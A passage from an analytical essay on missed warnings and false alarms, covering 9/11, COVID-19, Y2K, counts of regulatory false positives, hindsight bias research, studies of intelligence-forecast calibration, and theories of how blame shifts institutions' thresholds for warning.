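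The best-known warning is the President's Daily Brief of August 6, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was written for President Bush, who had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two of the analysts who worked on it wanted to tell him that the danger there was current and serious. The title is more alarming than the text, much of which concerns what bin Laden had wanted or planned between 1997 and 1999. The analysts also mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York and about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. They gave no date, target or method. Bush told the Commission that he had regarded the report as historical and had found the 70 investigations heartening. Nobody called a meeting about it. The article lacked the detail needed to stop the plot, but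 it was a warning that the threat might be inside the country, where the government had done least to prepare.

Much lower-ranking officials had the more specific evidence. The FBI agent in Phoenix who wrote in July about students at Arizona flight schools made four recommendations, including one to compile a list of such schools. No manager at headquarters saw his memo before the attacks. The memo was less prophetic than its reputation suggests, because he was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. The Commission doubted that acting on it would have uncovered the plot. But the memo might have made the FBI take more notice in August, when agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. A supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to keep someone from crashing a plane into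 the World Trade Center. An agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about the case on August 23, saw no link to al-Qaeda and did not raise it with the White House.

The search for two of the hijackers is harder to excuse. By March 2000 CIA cables showed that Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put them on the watchlist until August 24, 2001. An FBI analyst then asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The office assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. More experienced agents wanted to help but did not take part, because they and their colleagues misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators.

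The Commission's explanation is that nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it. Agencies that worked abroad were watching for attacks abroad, and domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the country. Nor did anyone handling the individual cases connect them with the reports that were alarming senior officials. Overall, the Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination was that no one had made it their job to work out how an attack using aircraft as weapons might happen and what signs would come before it. The idea itself was known, since the Commission notes that American intelligence had received a report in 1998 that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center.

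The Commission believed that a larger and different effort might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, but only with luck as well as skill. It could not say whether the dramatic reports of the summer were connected to the September plot, so some of the officials who warned so urgently may have been right about the danger but relied on evidence about something else.

### COVID-19

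The most important warnings in 2020 were public. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, described them in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). By January 3 he was worried enough about the new illness in China to email senior colleagues. He had seen earlier outbreaks stop. SARS killed 774 people in the early 2000s, and bird flu in Vietnam killed about 60 percent of those who caught it but never got much beyond 100 cases. Farrar saw these outbreaks as lucky escapes and warnings of something worse, but anyone who looked only at the death tolls could have taken them for a series of false alarms.

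On January 30 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alarm, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. On February 11 researchers at Imperial College London published their first estimate of the share of infected people who would die, about 1 percent. The British government's modelling committee did not include such an estimate in its agreed advice until after March 1. An Imperial modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the committee had lost time by waiting for comparable estimates from several independent groups. Waiting for independent estimates is good practice in most scientific work.

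Some leaders openly feared doing too much. In a speech in Greenwich on February 3, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned that panic over the coronavirus could lead countries to go beyond what was "medically rational" and do needless economic damage. The WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade when it declared the emergency. On February 28 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written for decades about how people misjudge risk, argued in a newspaper column that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. He was writing about the personal risk to people in places with few known cases, and he may have been right about that, but a low current risk is a poor guide to later risk when a disease is spreading exponentially.

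On February 7, 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu, but he kept playing it down in public. In March he told Woodward that he did not want to create a panic. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, takes this as the clearest sign that Trump was unwilling to act on what he knew. Yet Trump's first intelligence briefing on the virus, on January 23, had been reassuring and included the "good news" that it did not seem very deadly. In 2020 Dahl thought that American intelligence agencies had reported well once the outbreak became known. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and wrote in Just Security that they had done little more than repeat public information, much of it misleading.

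The virus was also spreading undetected. By late January or early February it was probably passing between people in the United States, at a level too low for the health authorities' surveillance to pick up. Britain could test only a small number of people, and by March 13 it was clear that it had several times more cases than officials had thought.

Two large inquiries have examined the delay. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up, reported in May 2021. It thought that the WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22, when its expert committee first met and could not agree. But it put more weight on what governments did after the declaration. Too many waited to see what would happen, and the Panel called February 2020 a lost month. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also called it a lost month in its November 2025 report on political decisions. Social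 Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) adds that government work slowed that month for the half-term school holiday. *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until March 2 and was optimistic that the outbreak would amount to nothing.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes a failure at nearly every stage. Officials lacked data, the health department gave misleading assurances, and ministers widely believed that the country was well prepared. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* attributes that confidence partly to the 2009 swine flu, which had turned out to be mild.

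Lack of information is a weaker excuse for what happened later in the year. By the autumn everyone knew what the virus could do, yet England imposed only weak restrictions despite warnings. In Wales, ministers were advised on October 5 that they needed to do more, but their two-week "firebreak" did not begin until October 23. In at least one case, the Inquiry judged a decision by its risk rather than its outcome. It criticised the four UK governments for relying heavily on vaccines in the second half of 2021, even though this turned out fairly well, because it thought the result would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

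### What a week cost

The Inquiry's most quoted finding is that if the lockdown of March 23, 2020 had begun a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July 1. The estimate comes from modelling. If infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week. A lockdown that starts a week earlier therefore starts with far fewer people infected, which leads to fewer later infections and deaths.

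The day after the report came out, a writer in UnHerd (2025) called the estimate not credible. It implied that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in the first wave by 48 percent, whereas a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, had found that lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by only about 3 percent on average. The writer also cited a study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths. The meta-analysis has been criticized too. The Guardian reported that a free-market think tank published it as a book before any scientific journal had published the final version. The book also includes an estimate from a different method, which puts the reduction at 10.7 percent in the spring of 2020, or about 23,000 lives across Europe. That happens to be the number the Inquiry thought a single week could have saved in England alone.

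The two estimates partly measure different things. An average across many countries combines places that locked down when the virus was scarce with others that did so when it was widespread, so it may be a poor guide to one country in the week when its cases were growing fastest. The Inquiry's figure assumes that the lockdown caused most of the fall in infections. If people had already begun to stay at home voluntarily, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. Because the figure is a modelled estimate of a hypothetical outcome, it should be read with a wide margin of error.

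The Inquiry defends the decision to lock down on March 23, but thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if governments had introduced milder steps, such as social distancing and isolation for people with symptoms, before March 16. Someone who believes that voluntary changes in behaviour accounted for most of the fall in infections could still accept this charge of delay. If the Inquiry is right, people who feared an overreaction in February may have helped to bring about a far more drastic response in March.

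Dominic Cummings, who was Johnson's chief adviser, disputes the Inquiry's account. In a statement reported by the BBC, he accused it of rewriting history and said that scientists and other experts had been "completely wrong" about most of the big questions in early 2020. The Inquiry criticised Cummings, so he has an interest in blaming others. But the slow agreement on the fatality estimate gives his complaint some support, and if he is right, ministers who trusted their advisers in February trusted the wrong people.

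### Specific warnings and receptive leaders

Erik Dahl, a political scientist who has studied all three cases, thinks that general warnings rarely help because officials receive too many of them. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that the world was vulnerable to a large outbreak of disease, but in the same testimony he warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. According to Dahl, leaders can prevent a disaster when they have precise and credible information about it and are willing to listen and act.

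In the months after Pearl Harbor, navy codebreakers in Hawaii learned to read much more of JN-25. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how they worked out that Japan was planning a major attack on Midway Island. This warning was more specific than those of 1941, when commanders knew that war was likely but not where to put their ships. Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, believed the codebreakers and sent his carriers to wait near Midway, where American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in June 1942.

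September 11 fits this account less neatly. Senior officials were receptive enough to close embassies and move a fleet, but the reports that reached them pointed to attacks abroad, and they never received the details that might have helped. COVID-19 is even harder to fit. By the end of January scientists had identified the virus and were counting cases, which is far more specific than a report that something terrible will happen somewhere. But governments did not know how many people in their own countries had it, and they could find out only by testing widely. Testing was itself part of a response, so leaders who waited for this information before responding could not get it.

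The burden of acting also differed. Putting two men on a watchlist takes almost no effort, while full alert in Hawaii wore out men and equipment, and closing a country's schools and businesses does enormous harm even when it is justified. In March 2020, Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, called the choices that COVID-19 presented excruciating and said that no amount of warning would remove such trade-offs (Pillar 2020, *Former CIA Officer*). A president could reasonably demand less evidence before searching for Mihdhar than before ordering people to stay at home.

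Even specific warnings are not always believed. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence had unusually detailed knowledge of its plans. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how analysts saw troops stay in Belarus after an exercise and blood supplies move towards the border. Officials still got the date wrong twice, expecting an attack on January 20 and then on February 16. France's military intelligence service knew about the build-up but thought that Russia had better options than conquering Ukraine, which it correctly expected to be extremely expensive. Allied intelligence services changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion, and Ukraine's own government thought almost to the end that Russia was bluffing. The warnings did not prevent the war, but they gave Western countries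 time to train and equip Ukrainian forces.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and most remedies make some other problem worse. Lowering the threshold for warning, for instance, brings more false alarms. Centralizing analysis makes it less likely that a clue will get lost, but it can also bury a dissenting opinion. Betts thought that agencies could make modest improvements and that the public would have to tolerate some disasters. Wohlstetter had similarly ended her book by urging readers to learn to live with uncertainty.

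Dahl calls this a depressing lesson and sees reason for optimism because American agencies have shared information better since 2001. He and Betts disagree less than they seem to, because Betts is talking about the long run, in which some attack will eventually succeed. Betts's claim is hard to test, since every new surprise confirms it and no run of successes can refute it. Even if some surprises are inevitable, that does not explain or excuse a particular failure, such as giving an FBI office 30 days to look for a known associate of terrorists.

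Betts is more persuasive than Dahl on false alarms, which Dahl's examples mostly leave out. Comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway is much better than studying Pearl Harbor alone, because it shows what separated a surprise from a successful defence. But the Japanese fleet was coming both times, so the comparison cannot show how often leaders receive a specific warning, believe it and turn out to be wrong. The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons was wrong, though it was specific enough to give a tonnage and the leaders who read it were certainly receptive. General Herron was also receptive in June 1940, when he kept his gun crews waiting for weeks for a raid from across the Pacific that never came.

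## Which errors history records, and attempts to count them

Historians remember General Herron's alert of June 1940 mainly because Japan did attack Hawaii eighteen months later. Most precautions against things that never happened leave few records. A few become famous as examples of hysteria, including some that may have worked. After a disaster, investigators go back through the files and usually find a warning. Counts of false alarms and missed warnings therefore depend partly on what people bothered to write down.

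### Averted disasters on the list of panics

The Y2K date fault appears on many lists of panics. Faulty programs would read "00" as 1900 and get ages, interest payments and expiry dates wrong. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion, and January 1, 2000 passed without major disruption.

The best evidence that Y2K repairs hardly mattered comes from countries and businesses that made few of them. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the English-speaking countries and had fared about as well. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare. On January 3, 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the normal number.

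But the fault was real, and it did harm where programmers missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so underestimated some women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The laboratory sent wrong results to more than 150 women before anyone noticed, months into 2000. The countries and firms that did little also benefited from other people's repairs. Many used standard software that its makers had already corrected, and countries that started late could copy fixes that others had tested. Many also relied less on computers.

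Y2K preparation probably averted disaster in some systems and wasted money in others. A bank or a hospital laboratory had good reason to check in advance, because a wrong figure can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a shop could have waited to see whether the till broke. A list with a single entry for Y2K cannot show this difference.

Environmental dangers have also ended up on lists of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that writers had presented as false alarms. They included acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, which governments had begun to tackle by treaty in 1987. Two books of the mid-1990s held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but in 1996 a federal research programme reported that it had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. It warned that the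 damage might spread if pollution did not fall.

The preservatives in bacon are a smaller example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators still allowed nitrites, but in 1978 they ordered bacon producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds. This looks like a modest and successful response to a real hazard, but the concern about nitrites later appeared on a list of "unfounded health scares".

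That list was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, which has accepted money from industry. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of their 88 cases. They also point to leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to dispute any hazard linked to their products, whether or not it was real. Someone who wants to discredit regulation has little reason to look for alarms that came true, although a compiler's interest does not make an entry wrong.

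### No witnesses to an extinction

Warnings of human extinction are a special case, because every one whose date has passed must look false to anyone still alive to check it. If a planet faces ten possible extinctions, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. If each has a 20 percent chance, the planet's chance of survival is only about 11 percent. Historians on a surviving planet of either kind would find the same record of ten warnings and no extinctions.

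Philosophers disagree about what the historians may conclude from their survival. Some think it is no evidence about the risk, because the historians could not have observed anything else. Others compare them to a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death either, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen had meant to miss. On this second view, survival favours the safer kind of planet, here by about 8 to 1.

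Even the second view offers little reassurance about new dangers. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for some 200,000 years, which would be extremely unlikely if natural hazards had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year. But nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. If human technology had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since then, the chance of surviving until now would still be about 44 percent. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence than a list of failed prophecies, because people survive them and can study them.

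### Why missed warnings are easy to find

Great disasters usually get an official inquiry, with staff, witnesses and access to secret files. A false alarm gets one only if it does great harm, as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons did by helping to start a war. No commission investigates a false alarm that merely kept gun crews waiting a few weeks for a raid. As a result, the record contains most of the great disasters, some ruinous false alarms and very few minor ones.

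The members of an inquiry also know the outcome of the events they examine. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's 1814 campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, so only one of them read the true outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

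Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 percent. Those who read that the British had won put the British chance at 57 percent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkha chance at 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two psychiatric cases. Reading that an outcome had occurred made it seem more likely in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

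In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. A third group guessed what other students, who had not learned the outcome, would have answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This task resembles the work of an inquiry, which has to decide what officials could have foreseen.

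Later research mostly supports Fischhoff. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the 1975 results. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect in 2021, and two more recent ones failed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated the actual outcome at 59 percent when they answered with hindsight and 49 percent when they tried to answer without it. Results were mixed in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, where participants misremembered their expectations in the usual direction but rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them.

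A shift of about ten points would not by itself make an unforeseeable attack look obvious. But real investigators have months to search for evidence that fits what happened, and participants in these experiments could not do that. Hindsight adds more to the record of missed warnings than to the record of false alarms, because inquiries mostly follow disasters.

Investigators will also nearly always find somebody who gave a warning. Suppose 1,000 commentators each predict one disaster a year, and each prediction has a 1 in 200 chance of coming true. About five commentators will appear to have foreseen a disaster each year, which makes about fifty successful predictions in a decade. People who interview only those who were right will hear about fifty stories of an expert whom nobody believed.

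Richard Clarke, the White House official who had urged his colleagues to stay on alert in the summer of 2001, later wrote a book of such stories with R. P. Eddy, another former official. *Warnings* (2017) begins with people who foresaw disasters but failed to persuade those in charge, including a scientist who warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans and an investigator who told regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud. Clarke and Eddy call them Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they derive a four-part checklist covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. They then apply it to people who were warning of future dangers, including pandemics, gene editing and AI.

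The book is useful on how organisations ignore good evidence. Its checklist is harder to trust, because it might fit someone whose warning is wrong just as well as someone who is right. Meredith Whitney, a banking analyst and one of the book's Cassandras, became famous for warning about the weakness of American banks before the financial crisis of 2008. She had the same expertise and independence when she made another prediction in December 2010. She said that 50 to 100 or more American local governments would default on their debts, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but no such wave of defaults came.

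### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published a volume of fourteen histories of hazards such as asbestos, all of them missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but judged none of the replies suitable. The introduction to the agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledges the lack of such examples as a gap. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter to fill it, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

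Hansen and Tickner wanted to test a common objection to the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. Critics say this leads to many needless rules. Hansen and Tickner found their 88 cases by searching books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where there were none, with national reviews or the research literature.

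A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but a decision to do more research did not. The 88 cases were classified as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
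|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was swine flu. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. That winter swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody. The vaccine therefore cannot explain its absence, which makes the case much easier to judge than Y2K.

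The American government required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in humans. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to use radiation to kill germs in canned bacon, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years, though later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

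The fourth case was Southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Whether this was a false alarm is debatable, since the blight did return.

Hansen and Tickner defend the original decisions in all four cases. They think, for example, that nobody in 1977 could have known that the mechanism by which saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to people. If they are right, the four cases were false alarms but not overreactions, at least at the start. Keeping the limits on irradiation after the evidence changed is harder to defend.

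Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count cannot support this comparison, because nobody searched for both kinds of error in the same way or held both to the same standard. They searched for false alarms and rejected 84 of the 88 candidates they found, while the agency's editors chose the missed dangers with the help of advisers. The 2013 volume even presents bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, as a missed danger, while Hansen and Tickner mention it as a case in which some scientists think precautionary rules go too far.

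The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to the original study within months. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but argued that the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. He said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, and had counted a risk as real because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure. With rules like these, he argued, researchers could fail to find false alarms even if there were many.

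Some entries support Cox's objection. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally regard it as safe. They also list homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of clogged arteries, but in large trials, treatments that lowered it did not prevent heart attacks. But ozone depletion and second-hand smoke still belong on the list of real dangers, and Cox's objection does not affect the 32 unsettled cases.

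### How the definition decides the count

The strict definition yields 4 false alarms out of 88, or 5 percent. It leaves out the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because health authorities went on recommending the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell because many parents believed the claim. If a false alarm is any warning of a danger that did not exist, the count could include some of the 11 unregulated cases. Including all 11 would raise it to 15, or 17 percent, but the total would probably be lower because one of them, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure women.

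The 32 unsettled cases matter more. If all of them proved harmless, the total could be as high as 47, or 53 percent. Even someone who completely rejects Cox's objection could therefore get figures from 5 to 53 percent from the same 88 cases.

The unsettled cases may not all turn out the same way. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which makes that case look much more like a false alarm. But the same category includes "mad cow disease", whose human form has killed 178 people in Britain. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and published their criteria so that others could try.

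An earlier count avoided part of the problem by starting from cases chosen because people argued about them at the time, so it included both valid warnings and false alarms. The cases came from Edward Lawless's 1977 account of public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. Decades later, the sociologist Allan Mazur judged 31 of them against what scientists had learned since. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not.

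This let Mazur compare true warnings with false ones, which a collection of false alarms alone would not have allowed. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

Mazur classed 42 percent of the alarms on his list as false. Hansen and Tickner found only 5 percent among their cases, even though every one had already been called a false alarm. They cite Mazur's book for eight of their cases, including mercury in fish, laundry detergents and corn leaf blight, and accept only the blight as a false alarm. Mazur asked whether a warning was true, while Hansen and Tickner also required that regulators had acted on it and that science had since all but cleared the suspected hazard.

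Neither number is a general rate. Mazur's sample is so small that, from sampling error alone, the true share among similar controversies could be anywhere from about 26 to 59 percent. The sample also includes only public warnings. A chemical that harmed people for years without any controversy would not be included, so Mazur could count false alarms but not missed dangers.

### Forecasts that nobody chose for their outcome

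Intelligence agencies produce forecasts all the time, and most never become famous. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) avoided selecting on the outcome by extracting every judgement, 3,881 in all, from the reports that fifteen Canadian government analysts had written on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. About 60 percent were plain forecasts, as opposed to explanations or conditional statements ("if this happens, then that will"). The analysts had given most of these forecasts a number from 0 to 10 for internal use. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts left after dropping those too vague to score and a few others.

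The analysts were on the right side of even odds 94 percent of the time. Their forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best forecasters in an earlier study by Tetlock. The scores remained good even when Mandel and Barnes put back the vague forecasts they had excluded and treated them as coin tosses.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found they could improve the forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by changing 7.5 out of 10 to 9 and 2.5 to 1. They suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials.

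Underconfidence can lead to either kind of error, depending on the threshold for acting. Suppose a minister responds only to dangers judged more than 80 percent likely. If analysts say 75 percent when the true figure is 90, the minister will ignore a real danger. Another minister, who responds to anything above 20 percent, will act needlessly when analysts say 25 percent and the true figure is 10. The analysts have not leaned towards alarm or reassurance in either case.

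Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the study but doubted that Canadian analysts were as superior as they appeared. Ninety-six percent of the forecasts extended less than a year ahead, while many in Tetlock's earlier work extended five years or more. Experts rated the difficulty of each question afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings. More than half of the forecasts had been almost perfect, which suggests that many questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers also noted that the scoring method gives every error equal weight, so an analyst whose only error was about the Third World War would rank near the top.

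Mandel and Barnes answered part of this in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which covers 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 2,013 used phrases such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into probabilities, and these forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. The analysts did as well on the key judgements of their reports as on the rest, and the researchers found no support for the idea that the analysts had scored well mainly because the topics were easy.

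Other officials err in the opposite direction. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. More than two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. They were also more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one.

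The two results are compatible. Friedman measured quick guesses in a survey, while the Canadian forecasts had gone through managers and colleagues over days or weeks. Training that suits one group may harm the other. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that American agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence but almost ignore underconfidence, which could make analysts who already hedge too much hedge even more.

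### What a fair dataset would need

No comparable dataset exists for warnings about new technologies. To build one, researchers would have to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended. They might take every warning about a technology in certain newspapers and scientific journals in certain years, much as Mandel and Barnes took every judgement in a set of reports. To find missed dangers, they would need a second list, such as all the chemicals that came into wide use in a given decade. They could then look for harm among the chemicals that nobody had warned about, and identify those that rightly drew no warning, which no other record contains.

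For each warning, the researchers would record what harm was predicted, how likely it was said to be and by when. Many warnings would be too vague to score. Among the Canadian forecasts that had numbers, about a fifth had no clear outcome, even though professionals had written them for decision-makers. The share would surely be higher among newspaper warnings, and the researchers should report it, because dropping vague warnings could change the result.

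Someone who does not know the outcome should grade the evidence behind each warning, to avoid hindsight bias. The grader could record whether the person giving the warning was an expert, whether the people building the technology shared the worry, and whether the argument explained how the harm would happen. Finding a grader who does not know the outcome would be easy for an obscure food dye but nearly impossible for thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects around 1960. For famous cases, graders might have to rely on assessments written at the time.

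A count should record whether the danger was real separately from what people did about it. For averted disasters, it should also estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted, with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. Places that did nothing can help with this estimate, as they did for swine flu. Where experts still disagree about a danger, one team that favours precaution and another that distrusts it could classify the case independently and publish both counts, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the classifiers rather than the evidence.

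The dataset would also have to record the size of each harm, since a hundred needless warning labels may matter less than one missed epidemic. Even careful researchers would have a problem with warnings of human extinction, because they could only ever record false alarms, averted disasters and warnings that are still unresolved.

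## What institutions did after a false alarm

The case against learning from past alarms rests partly on the claim that people who have seen many false alarms become harder to alarm. Institutions are a good place to test this claim because officials write down their reasons and inquiries later examine them. Two theories predict that a false alarm will make an institution slower to act next time, but they differ on how long the effect should last.

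### Blame and the threshold

Tetlock and Mellers call their theory the *beta-shift cycle*, where beta is a forecaster's threshold for issuing a warning. A cycle might begin when an agency misses an attack. Critics blame the agency, so its analysts start to warn on weaker evidence. Many of the extra warnings are false, which damages the agency's reputation. Its analysts then raise their threshold to repair that reputation, and sooner or later they miss something again.

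Blame can move a forecaster's threshold for warning without improving the forecaster's skill. In the earlier example, the wary and sceptical forecasters had equal skill, and 10 regimes in 1,000 were unstable. The wary forecaster warns about nine of the ten and raises about 495 false alarms. If complaints push this forecaster to the sceptic's threshold, the false alarms fall to about 69, but the forecaster now misses five of the ten unstable regimes, and blame for those misses will push the threshold back down. A forecaster who instead learned to distinguish unstable regimes from stable ones better, raising d′ from 1.48 to 2.5, could keep the false alarms at 69 and still catch eight or nine of the ten.

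Tetlock and Mellers suspect that blame also gets in the way of this kind of learning. An agency that expects criticism for every error has a reason to write forecasts that nobody can score. In their invented example, analysts expect North Korea's new leadership to continue its threats but add that its policy could shift sharply in either direction. Such a forecast would look wise whether North Korea attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or did nothing new. The agency would also learn nothing from it about which of its analysts and methods were good.

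Tetlock and Mellers call their curves for the agencies' accuracy "purely speculative", because nobody had measured that accuracy. The theory claims that thresholds move after blame and that skill stays the same. Historical episodes can test the first claim much better than the second.

### The hot stove

Institutions may become hesitant even if nobody blames them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe what they call the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. People and organisations tend to repeat what worked and drop what didn't. If their first attempts make something look better than it is, they try it again and discover their mistake, but if the attempts make it look worse than it is, they stop and so never find out that they were wrong to stop.

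Suppose a precaution costs $1 million each time and saves $10 million when the danger is real, which is one time in five. On average it gains $1 million per use. If 100 agencies each try it once, about 80 of them will respond to a false alarm, lose $1 million and, if they judge by results, give up the precaution. If they wait for five alarms before judging, only about 33 will have seen only false alarms. Denrell and March likewise find that slower learning reduces the bias. But slow learners also persist longer with useless practices.

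The hot stove effect should be weaker for most warnings than for restaurants. A person who never goes back to a restaurant won't learn that the food has improved, but an official who ignores alarms will certainly find out if disaster strikes. The effect should be stronger where people can learn the value of a response only by trying it, as with a military strike, and where the danger is so rare that many false alarms come before a real one. Under the beta-shift cycle, caution about warning should last until the next disaster brings new blame, whereas the hot stove effect could last indefinitely.

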